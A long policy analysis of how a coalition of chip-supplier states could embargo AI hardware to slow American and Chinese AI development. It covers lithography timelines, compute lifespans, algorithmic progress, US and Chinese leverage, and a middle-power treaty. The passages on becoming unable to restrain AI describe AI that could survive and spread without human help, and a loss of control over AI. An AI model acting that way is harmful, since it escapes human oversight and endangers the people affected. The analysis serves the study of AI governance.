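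According to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*, analysts at the Swiss bank UBS examined patents and found that Chinese work on light sources and lasers was about where ASML stood in 2004, fifteen years before it mass-produced EUV machines. They expect no viable Chinese alternative to EUV machines within a decade. For immersion machines, they expect high-volume manufacturing in two to five years.

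The most optimistic dates come from people close to the Chinese programme. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a machine that produced EUV light but no chips. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed another EUV light source and promised to commercialise it within three to five years. It produces 15 watts, according to Li's *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (2026), while ASML's light sources produce about 600. South Korean specialists quoted by Jo in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) see such announcements partly as bids for funding and for looser export controls.

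| Forecast | Basis | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | ASML's history | 7-nanometre chips in commercial production, 2032–2038 | 5-nanometre chips in commercial production, 2037–2044 |
| UBS, September 2026 | Patents | Machines in high-volume manufacturing, 2028–2031 | No viable machine before about 2036 |
| Reuters' sources, December 2025 | Knowledge of the project | No date | First working chips, 2030 (official target 2028) |

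Much of the disagreement arises because the forecasts refer to different milestones. ASML had early EUV machines from 2006, but chipmakers did not use them for commercial production until 2019. China could likewise print its first EUV chips in 2030 and still need most of another decade to make them cheaply and in large numbers. UBS's comparison with 2004 also points to about 2041, well within AI Futures Project's range.

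The forecasts for immersion machines are harder to reconcile. They differ partly because making many machines is easier than using them to make 7-nanometre chips at a profit. Recent news slightly supports UBS's forecast. Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, has begun producing immersion machines for delivery to Chinese chipmakers in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). But China plans only five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to a report carried by Euronext, while ASML shipped 131 in 2025. The first five are for testing, and nobody has published how fast or how accurately they work.

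None of these forecasts assumes a complete embargo, which could move the dates in either direction. Chinese chipmakers have avoided domestic lithography machines because ASML's are better, so Chinese toolmakers have had little chance to improve their products in working fabs. An embargo would end that reluctance at once, but it would also cut off the foreign parts that the toolmakers still use. The Shenzhen prototype contains components from old ASML machines and from the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical parts of the new immersion machines come from Japan, and that late deliveries limit China to making five this year.

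Chinese engineers can copy solutions that took ASML years to find, and former ASML employees have helped them do so. AI could also speed up simulation, software and the analysis of experiments. AI Futures Project considers this a large source of uncertainty, which is a good reason not to rely too heavily on dates in the 2040s.

### How long new supply would stay down

Deliveries of new AI chips in the United States would fall close to zero within a few months and probably stay very low through 2027. Modest production could resume between 2028 and 2030, once American plants could package chips and Micron could make more memory at home. Returning to the 2026 volume would take perhaps three years from the start of the embargo if existing fabs found other sources of photoresist and kept their Dutch machines running, and perhaps seven if they often failed to. Growing far beyond that volume would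 require new EUV machines and could take more than a decade.

China would lose its imported chips immediately and about a third of Huawei's output soon afterwards. Its remaining production would depend on spare parts and photoresist. China could not expand production on a large scale until it had its own immersion machines with no Japanese parts, which suggests a delay of about five to twelve years. EUV production would probably come later. The embargo would hold China back for longer, but the United States would lose far more new computing power in the first few years.

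Taiwan's absence would do more than any other country's to undo the embargo on the United States. TSMC could go on shipping chips within weeks, and the other members could limit those shipments only by extending the embargo to the inputs Taiwan needs. South Korea could refuse to send memory to Taiwan, which would leave TSMC with Micron's share of the supply or with slower kinds of memory. The Netherlands and Japan could stop servicing and supplying TSMC's fabs.

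South Korea's absence would do less damage at first, because its memory chips are of little use without processors and packaging. Samsung also makes processors and could take over some of TSMC's American customers, but moving their designs to Samsung would take years.

The Netherlands is the most important member for restraining China. If it stayed out and ASML kept selling and servicing immersion machines, SMIC and CXMT could continue to expand, provided they could still get photoresist. Germany could eventually prevent this by withholding optics from ASML. If Japan stayed out, both the United States and China would have the chemicals to keep their existing fabs running, and Chinese toolmakers would have the parts for their own immersion machines. Germany's absence would matter least, because its most important optics can reach either country only through ASML.

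## What existing chips and better algorithms would still allow

If the five suppliers stopped deliveries, American and Chinese developers would still have the chips already in their data centres. They could run these chips for years and move more of them to the most advanced work, while researchers found ways to get more out of each one. An embargo would therefore slow AI development without stopping it.

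### How long the installed base would last

The amount of compute in use would rise for a few months after deliveries stopped, as customers started running chips they had already bought. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that customers had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but were running only 12 to 16 million, assuming chips take three to six months to enter service.

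Failures would then slowly reduce the total. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. TrendForce reports that this amounts to about 9 per cent of chips failing each year. At that rate, 62 per cent of the installed chips would still work after five years. The share still working may be higher, because a fault can interrupt a training run without ruining the chip.

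How much existing chips could still do would depend heavily on repairs. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month in IBM's AI clusters, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. At those rates, a cluster that nobody could repair would lose between a fifth and nearly half of its hardware in a year. Operators could strip failed machines for parts, but they would also need working machines in reserve. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) uses two and a half years of error records from one large system to project that bigger systems would need 5 to 20 per cent spare capacity.

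Companies that own old chips say the chips last well. According to Goedecke, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia began making in 2020. Google says its eight-year-old chips are still fully used. Both companies benefit if investors believe that chips last. The main contrary claim, that heavily used chips last one to three years, comes from an unnamed Alphabet specialist whose identity Tom's Hardware could not verify.

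An embargo would also remove one reason to retire working chips. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a data centre with limited power can earn more by replacing old chips with new ones that do more work per watt. Owners who couldn't buy new chips would keep the old ones. Cloud companies traditionally assumed that chips last about six years, according to AFP (2025), but many chips could probably be used for longer under an embargo. Most of the world's AI compute is also less than a year old.

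### Moving chips to frontier work

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Together, the leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier divisions of Google and Meta) probably had less than half. Much of the rest runs smaller companies' models, open-weight models and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

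If a laboratory's share of a frozen world total of compute rose from 10 to 50 per cent, its compute would grow fivefold. With growth of 3.3-fold a year, that increase would normally take ln 5 / ln 3.3 = 1.35 years, or about 16 months. At the more recent growth rate of 2.6-fold, it would take 20 months.

Only one company could gain this much. If the five leading developers together went from 45 to 90 per cent of the world's compute, each would only double its compute, equal to about seven months of growth at the 3.3-fold rate. A government that wanted the larger gain would have to favour one developer or merge several. China could do the same, but with only about a tenth of the world's compute.

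An embargo would make computing time more expensive, and fast-growing AI companies could outbid most other users, so many chips would move to them without any government order. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. By May it had agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

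Some of the extra chips would be too old or too far apart to be used together in one large training run, but they could still run experiments or serve customers, which would free the best clusters for training. Epoch AI expects Anthropic and OpenAI to take a much larger share of world compute within a few years even without an embargo, so they would gain less from reallocation if an embargo came later.

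### Better algorithms on the same chips

Algorithmic progress has much the same effect as extra hardware. Using a method that needs only a third of the compute is like tripling the number of chips. Researchers multiply the actual compute by the efficiency gain and call the result effective compute.

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress is based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.7 each year.

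Newer estimates vary widely. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) supports the low end. It uses falling AI prices to estimate about 3-fold a year, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. The high end comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which compares models from 2023 to 2025. One way of averaging its results gives 60-fold and another gives 16-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

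The highest estimates measure how quickly other developers can catch up with a capability that already exists. They know the result is possible, and they can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. The leading developer has no stronger model to copy, so the lower estimates are probably a better guide to its progress.

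Carlsmith uses the older estimate to ask how long the leader could pause before a rogue developer caught up. If the compute needed halves every eight months, a developer with a share *s* of the leader's compute catches up after 8 × log₂(1/*s*) months. That is 27 months with 10 per cent of the leader's compute and 53 months, or nearly four and a half years, with 1 per cent.

A third-country coalition would face a harder problem, because the developers outside it are already the leaders. Carlsmith's rogue developer spends years catching up to a level that someone else has already reached, which gives other countries time to find and stop it. An American laboratory at the frontier has *s* = 1 in the formula and a catch-up time of zero. Each improvement in its algorithms immediately makes more capable models possible.

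The embargo would still remove a large part of the growth in effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) breaks annual growth into better hardware (1.5-fold), more investment (2.5-fold) and better algorithms (3-fold). These multiply to about 11-fold growth a year, which the paper rounds down to 10-fold. If compute stopped growing, only the 3-fold improvement from algorithms would remain.

Capability tends to rise with the logarithm of effective compute, so it would grow at ln 3 / ln 10, or 48 per cent, of its previous pace. After three years, effective compute would have grown 27-fold instead of 1,000-fold. Without the freeze, developers would have reached 27-fold growth in about 17 months, so a three-year freeze would set them back by about 19 months.

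The table repeats these calculations for faster algorithmic progress. The last two columns assume that compute would otherwise have grown 3.3-fold a year.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Catch-up time with 10% of the leader's compute | Catch-up time with 1% | Leader's pace on frozen compute | Setback from a three-year freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 50 months | 48% of normal | 19 months |
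| 10-fold | 12 months | 24 months | 66% of normal | 12 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months | 77% of normal | 8 months |

Reallocating compute would shorten the setback further. A laboratory that also increased its share of compute fivefold would have 135 times its original effective compute after three years, even if algorithmic progress were only threefold a year. Its setback would be about ten months, and any chips that the United States or China still managed to make would shorten it more.

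### Whether research would slow without more compute

The actual setbacks may be longer than these, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. They test ideas by training models, and many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how AI capability depends on compute. It measures capability by how long a human would need for the software tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate. In the model, this task length depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, *A*. Efficiency improves according to d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) *E*^λ, where *E* is the compute used for experiments, and new ideas become harder to find at a faster rate when β is larger. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of task length eventually halves too.

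If *E* were frozen, efficiency would keep rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. If β were 1, for example, efficiency would gain the same absolute amount each year. Starting from a pace of 3-fold a year, it would improve 4.3-fold in three years instead of 27-fold. A three-year freeze would set developers back by about 28 months instead of 19.

Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of the model against two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, models of different sizes used the same algorithms, and task length rose with training compute roughly as predicted. They do not consider the result decisive because it covers only two families and the gains seemed to level off in the largest models.

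Other evidence suggests that frontier progress depends on growing compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most frontier gains to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in training compute, while shared algorithmic improvements contributed a factor of 7.5. Some innovations also work better at larger scale. Epoch AI describes an experiment comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. If training runs stopped growing, efficiency gains that come from larger scale would stop too.

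*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that, because compute was growing, researchers may have favoured methods that work at large scale. A lasting compute shortage would give them a reason to develop methods that make better use of small training runs instead.

AI now does much of the research, but the model of Whitfill and colleagues leaves this out because they assume that experiments need compute and that labour, whether human or AI, is never the limit. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of research and development work at Anthropic that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

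METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated in November 2026 that the company was also advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In July, Anthropic judged that its newest model did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has since crossed it.

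If AI made algorithmic progress twice as fast, an embargo would achieve very little. Progress would rise from 3-fold to 9-fold a year, close to the 10-fold annual growth in effective compute that developers had before the freeze.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI, so a compute shortage had little chance to appear. METR's finding therefore does not show that AI R&D would keep accelerating if compute were frozen.

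Studies reach opposite answers on whether more research labour can make up for limited compute, depending on how they model experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports results from two models. In one, research labour can readily replace compute. In the other, which assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest AI models, extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra compute. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. They calculate that one leading developer's existing compute could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level at similar running costs. The limit would then be the number of experiments these AI researchers could run.

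A three-year freeze in chip supply would probably set the leading developers back by between a few months and a little over two years. The longer setbacks would occur only if AI research still needed ever more compute. Lifland and colleagues all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. An embargo that began after that would have to restrain developers who already had this AI and the chips to run it.

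### How restraint could become infeasible

A delay helps little if governments lose the ability to restrain AI while it lasts. Barnett, who works at MIRI, describes fifteen ways this could happen and rates five as almost impossible to reverse. Two are continued algorithmic progress and the discovery of much more efficient kinds of AI. The other three are the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of AI that can survive and spread without human help. He also counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help to build a more dangerous successor.

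A third-country coalition could influence these five only by slowing the work that leads to them. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Even 100,000 H100s would be only about 0.25 per cent of the installed base. The finished model could run on a few chips, and its developer could not prove to other countries that it had deleted every copy.

The coalition would have more influence over the spread of hardware. Members could record the chips on their own territory, stop smugglers from using their ports, and let small customers rent computing time instead of buying chips. They could also restrict domestic research into distributed training, which links small clusters so that developers don't need a large, visible data centre. But frontier companies publish such research themselves, and Barnett thinks governments would probably need to restrict AI research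 to hold back progress for more than a few months. The coalition could not impose those restrictions on laboratories in California or Beijing.

The coalition's greatest influence would be over new chip production. Barnett wants governments to keep the supply chain concentrated, because they can track new chips far more easily when only a few factories make them. The Netherlands and Japan could help by refusing to sell chipmaking machines to countries unlikely to accept future inspections. A complete embargo could eventually make the supply chain less concentrated, because it would give both the United States and China a strong reason to build their own. Barnett rates the loss of control over new production as difficult to reverse, so an embargo might gain the coalition a delay but leave it with much less to withhold later.

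## American and Chinese power over the same suppliers

The estimates of an embargo's effects assumed that neither the United States nor China could force the five supplier states to resume deliveries. Both have ways to try, because companies such as ASML need American parts and Chinese materials, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on the United States for their defence.

### How American law applies to a Dutch machine

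Export controls usually cover goods that leave a country's own territory. The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) extends American controls to goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology. It works in four steps:

1. The US Commerce Department names the products it wants to control and the countries or companies that must not receive them.
2. A foreign product falls under the rule if it comes directly from American technology or software, or from a plant whose main equipment does.
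3. The manufacturer then needs an American licence to export the product, even if it has never been in the United States. Commerce can refuse.
4. A company that exports anyway risks fines, seizure of its assets and the loss of American technology, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

A separate rule normally applies when controlled American content makes up more than 25 per cent of a foreign product, but the United States has lowered the threshold to zero for some chipmaking machines.

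In 2020 the Commerce Department used the FDPR to cut Huawei off from TSMC, even though TSMC made the chips in Taiwan.

ASML is at least as exposed. Its Cymer division builds the EUV light source in San Diego, according to *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026). ASML also makes its EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, according to *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a study by Dylan, a former policy official at the UK AI Security Institute. Its largest research site outside Europe is in Connecticut, and its tools for finding defects come from San Jose. Less than 1 per cent of its 2025 revenue of more than €32 billion came from Europe, and nearly all the rest came from Asia and the United States.

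Washington could use the FDPR to stop ASML from supplying China, but not to make ASML supply a factory in Arizona, because the rule can only forbid sales. If the Dutch government halted deliveries to American factories, the United States could retaliate by withholding the San Diego light sources, and ASML could not then build EUV machines for anyone. That would partly achieve the aim of a coalition that wanted the world to make fewer AI chips.

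However, this would be very expensive for the Netherlands. ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the European Union. The US government could probably also direct ASML's American sites to serve American chip factories first, which would help keep those factories' existing machines running.

### Dutch export limits since 2018

The Dutch government has restricted ASML's exports several times, always after American pressure. In 2018 it approved a licence to export EUV machines to China. American officials then lobbied against the licence, and the government let it lapse in 2019 before ASML had shipped any machines, according to van der Lugt's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip* (2024).

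The next dispute was over the older immersion DUV machines. President Biden raised them with the Dutch prime minister in January 2023, and the two governments reached an unpublished deal later that month. Van der Lugt reports that the United States brought its support for Ukraine into the negotiations. In June the Netherlands announced licence requirements for the most precise models. Four months later the United States claimed control over less precise ones too, using the zero threshold for American parts. The Netherlands adopted matching rules in September 2024.

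Dylan interviewed former American and Dutch officials to find out whether ASML had given the Netherlands any bargaining power. Some of the evidence suggests it had. The United States restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022, partly to persuade the Dutch to follow. ASML also kept shipping after the deal, and China's share of ASML's immersion machine sales rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 45 per cent in 2023.

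The Dutch had gained little. The Dutch and American governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Netherlands revoked some of ASML's licences soon after Washington learned how much the company was shipping. One American official called the FDPR a "pistol on the table". The Biden administration held back from using it mainly because it valued its alliances, and partly because foreign companies might redesign their products without American parts. None of the American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

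This is good evidence that the Netherlands could not easily resist Washington alone. It is weaker evidence about a coalition embargo, because the Dutch were trying to keep selling to China and never threatened to withhold machines from the United States. The American officials did not fear such a threat, and several found it hard to imagine the Dutch making one. That suggests the Dutch were cautious, but it is little evidence of what would happen if they stopped being cautious.

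### The MATCH Act

Congress is now trying to write this pressure into law. The US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would push allies to adopt American restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China. The version introduced that spring would give allied governments 150 days to comply, and US agencies could extend the deadline once by up to 90 days. If an ally still had not complied, the United States would impose the controls itself.

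That version covers foreign machines with any American content. It also covers machines containing chips presumably designed or made with American technology, which would include almost any modern machine. Companies would need licences to service equipment at China's advanced factories, and the United States would refuse to grant them. Servicing includes remote repairs, software updates and maintenance advice. The law would expire after five years.

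On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which included a softened MATCH Act. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said the new version would still ban the use of American technology in several important tools that companies may now export to China (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). Congress was on track to pass the measure within days (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

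The Dutch government has fought the bill. Its trade minister planned to lobby in Washington that same week, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), and its foreign minister said in Beijing in November that the Netherlands makes its own decisions on export controls. China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue. JPMorgan estimates that the proposed controls would cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent, as 葉 (2026) reports in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*.

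For a coalition that wanted to restrain both powers, the bill would bring American help in enforcing much of the embargo on China, including the ban on servicing, which would hurt Chinese factories most. But it would also tie Dutch and Japanese toolmakers more closely to American rules, and it would not limit supplies to the United States.

### Pax Silica and access to American models

Most of the supplier states have also joined Pax Silica, a group run by the US State Department that aims to build secure supply chains for minerals, chips, data centres and AI models. Its 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the European Union, to which the Netherlands and Germany belong, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The EU joined in June 2026, after France initially opposed membership.

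A draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August 2026, would make it harder for Pax Silica members to organise separately. It describes signing the Pax Silica declaration as a commitment that countries cannot combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was an AI cooperation organisation that China had launched in July with 29 founding members. But the draft does not name China, and Brookings points out that its wording could cover initiatives unconnected to China. It would almost certainly cover a coalition to restrain American AI development. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

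Washington can also withhold AI models. The June 2026 licensing order led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Europeans lost access for nearly three weeks, according to Casteels. Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers in allied countries had no remedy under their contracts.

Those countries had done nothing to provoke the order. A deliberate cut-off could last much longer and include cloud computing. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence, so losing it would weaken members' security as well as their economies.

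Cutting off the coalition would also hurt the United States. American developers would lose foreign revenue that helps pay for their data centres, and customers could turn to Chinese open-weight models. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, already expects the June order to push other countries towards Chinese models, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*.

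### Dependence on American defence

Taiwan depends on the United States more than any other supplier does. China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. Its armed forces have repeatedly rehearsed a blockade of Taiwan, which imports nearly all its fuel. The United States has no treaty obligation to defend Taiwan, but a 1979 law commits it to providing defensive weapons, and the possibility that American forces would intervene helps deter an attack.

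If Taiwan stopped selling AI chips to the United States, it would put this protection at risk by removing one of the main reasons for it. American leaders have a strong interest in keeping TSMC's factories out of Chinese hands while those factories supply American companies, and they would have less reason to risk a war over them if the supply stopped.

South Korea and Japan have defence treaties with the United States, which keeps tens of thousands of troops in each country. Neither has nuclear weapons, and both rely on American ones to deter North Korea and China. The Netherlands and Germany have NATO allies in Europe, but they still count on American forces and American help for Ukraine.

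It is hard to tell how far Washington would go. American bases in Japan and South Korea also serve American purposes, and withdrawing from them would help China. A government that often threatened to withdraw its protection might lead its allies to plan without it. Allies have recently shown little sign of doing so, though. ChinaTalk observes that they did not "blow up" over American threats to annex Greenland and leave NATO.

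### What China can withhold

China's strongest economic weapon is its control of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, lasers and electronics. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, it began requiring licences to export seven of these metals and the magnets that contain them. Within two months, magnet shortages had stopped some car production in Europe, Japan and the United States.

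In October 2025 China announced much broader rules that resembled the FDPR. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the products' value, and Beijing would have reviewed uses in advanced chips case by case. China suspended the October rules for a year after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, but kept the April ones. ASML's machines use rare-earth magnets to move wafers very precisely, so a determined Chinese government could disrupt the production of these machines as well as cars.

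A dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, had already shown how effective such pressure can be. Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and other products. In 2025 it began moving production know-how to China, according to Bruegel's *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* (2026). The Dutch government froze the company's assets, and a court removed its Chinese chief executive.

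Beijing responded by blocking exports of Nexperia chips to the EU. The company makes the wafers in Hamburg but sends them to Dongguan, in southern China, for cutting and packaging, so even chips made from European wafers could not return to Europe. European carmakers feared they would have to stop production, and the Dutch government suspended its intervention about seven weeks after it began.

The Netherlands acted alone in the Nexperia dispute, over a company most voters had never heard of, and might hold out longer over a danger it considered existential. But the chips China withheld were cheap and technically simple. An embargo on China's AI industry would threaten Beijing far more than that intervention did, and Beijing would probably respond by restricting exports of more than one product.

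### The argument that dependence is mutual

Both powers also need what the supplier states provide. In *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, Park (2026) argues that the United States cannot substantially slow China's technological development without Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. American AI plans depend even more directly on foreign factories, memory and machines.

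Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, proposes a strategy based on this dependence. It argues that Europe cannot make all its own chips at a reasonable cost and should instead control inputs that others cannot do without. Other powers would then need Europe's cooperation for measures such as export controls, and Europe could credibly threaten to retaliate if they used their own chokepoints against it. Countries that relied on European supplies would also have a commercial interest in keeping Europe stable and prosperous. Japan follows a similar strategy, which its government calls "strategic indispensability", according to ECFR's *Chips on the menu*.

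The FDPR does not refute this argument, because it lets Washington stop a Dutch machine from reaching Shanghai but does not help it replace that machine. If the supplier states acted together and accepted the consequences, the United States would face a shortage that it could not end through licence rules.

Even so, most of the leverage Bruegel describes is for self-defence. The need for Dutch cooperation gives The Hague influence because it can refuse to restrict sales to China, but a restraint coalition would want those sales restricted. A threat to retaliate works best if nobody has to carry it out. Brookings advises against treating these supplies as leverage at all, because doing so would invite the confrontation that middle powers should avoid. Persuading Washington to drop a tariff is also easier than making it give up a technology it considers essential to its security.

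### Speed, substitutes and unity

Dylan proposes three conditions for real leverage. A middle power must control something the leading power cannot easily replace, the leading power must lose more from a cut-off than the middle power, and the middle power must be able to withstand escalation for as long as necessary. The table compares what each side could withhold.

| What a government could withhold | Who would suffer first | How soon | Available substitutes |
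|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips made in Taiwan | American AI companies | Weeks | Too few for several years |
| New Dutch lithography machines | Chipmakers planning new factories | More than a year | None for EUV |
| The best American AI models | Users in coalition countries | The same day | Weaker Chinese open-weight models |
| American parts for EUV machines | ASML and its suppliers | Probably months | None for the light source |
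| Chinese rare earths and packaged chips | Carmakers and machine builders | Weeks to months | Few in the short run |
| American military protection | Taiwan, South Korea and Japan | As soon as an enemy doubts it | None for many years |

On its own, the Netherlands would struggle to outlast the United States or China. American and Chinese retaliation could begin hurting its economy within weeks, while a ban on new lithography machines would take more than a year to limit American chip production. Withholding spare parts and engineers would work sooner, but American factories would still have ASML's sites in San Diego and Connecticut nearby.

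Taiwan could hurt the United States almost as quickly as the United States could hurt Taiwan. Taiwan's participation in the coalition would also help ASML, because TSMC, ASML's largest customer, would still be free to buy its machines. But TSMC buys new machines mainly to serve customers such as Nvidia, so its orders would soon fall if it could no longer sell to them. Taiwan would have the fastest means of pressure of any member, but it would also be the member most endangered by losing American protection.

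The coalition is in a somewhat better position on how easily each side could replace what the other supplies. The United States would need years to replace Taiwanese chip packaging and Korean memory chips, and longer to replace Dutch lithography machines. Coalition members could stockpile rare earths in advance and download Chinese open-weight models, which Beijing could not take back, but they could not prepare for losing American security guarantees in the same way.

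The coalition's greatest weakness is its lack of unity. Under EU law, each member state decides on its own export controls. Schenk (2026), in *Chips Act 2.0 and beyond*, points out that every decision about ASML therefore falls on the Dutch government alone, "and so does the retaliation". He wants the EU to take over these decisions so that all its members share the burden. Bruegel considers it more workable for governments to keep the final say but consult one another and share information, because national intelligence services hold much of what export officials need to know. Neither reform would bind Taiwan, South Korea or Japan.

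Governments also have to make their own companies comply. During the 2023 dispute over shipments to China, ASML's chief executive told American officials that the Dutch government was to blame, and the government was surprised by how many machines the company had sold.

American policymakers are also divided over how much to sell to China. In 2025 the White House backed Nvidia's successful campaign to keep an earlier chip bill out of the defence budget, according to The Business Times, and in 2026 it told European officials that the MATCH Act was Congress's initiative. But an embargo on American AI companies would probably unite the White House and Congress.

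European governments once defeated an American attempt to control their companies. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American firms and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. Western European governments ordered companies on their territory to carry on, and the administration withdrew the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act is less likely to provoke such resistance, because the pipeline mattered to Europe's energy security, while sales to China mainly matter to a few firms. Governments that saw superintelligence as a threat to their survival would have a stronger motive to resist than in 1982. But they would also need a larger concession from the United States, which would have to accept losing most of its new AI chips rather than just let a pipeline go ahead.

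## Trade sanctions and the proposed middle-power agreement

Retaliation is easier to bear if many countries share it. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori and co-authors from Conjecture and ControlAI, builds on this idea. It is the most detailed proposal that rejects Carlsmith's assumption. Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* also looks to a coalition of middle-tier countries, but Amadori and co-authors set out what the members would do and when.

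Their earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, explains why they want a coalition. They expect the leading state's advantage to keep growing once AI does most of the work of improving AI, until that state can overpower every other. The race could also end in a loss of control over AI, or in a war started by a superpower that was falling behind. Middle powers have little chance of winning the race. They could ally themselves with a superpower and hope it treats them well, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". But even if that superpower won, kept control of its AI and avoided a major war, it could later violate their sovereignty, and they would have no recourse.

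### What members would do

Members would first accept limits on their own AI development and let others check their compliance. Amadori and co-authors suggest doing this through rules like Articles IV to IX of the MIRI treaty, which cover the monitoring of chip clusters, the chip supply chain and research. The United States and China would not need to take part at the start.

Members would also pressure countries that stayed outside by restricting exports of AI hardware and software to them and imports of AI services from them. Earlier treaties contain similar rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, forbids members from selling certain chemicals to states that have not joined.

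The agreement would also set red lines for AI research and development and attach a countermeasure to each. As a non-member crossed more of them, members would move from stricter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally full economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence. All members would impose each penalty together, so non-members would know what to expect and could not easily punish one country for the coalition's decision.

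Agreeing on the penalties in advance would avoid some of the usual delays. EU sanctions, for instance, need the unanimous approval of 27 governments. But members would still have to establish that a country had crossed a red line, without being able to inspect its laboratories. American companies publish a good deal about their work, including Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is now done by AI. They would probably publish less if doing so could trigger an embargo.

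AI already does so much of Anthropic's research that, if the red line were set at substantial automation, the leading developers might cross it before the agreement took effect. The coalition would then have to either start with severe penalties or move the line.

### Which countries could reach the threshold

The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 per cent of both the world's GDP and its population. Until then, governments could sign it to show one another that they were willing to act, without taking on the full burden or provoking the superpowers while the coalition was weak.

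The richest likely members would easily pass the GDP test but not the population test. The table uses GDP at 2026 market exchange rates and recent population estimates.

| Group | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany | 11.3% | 3.6% |
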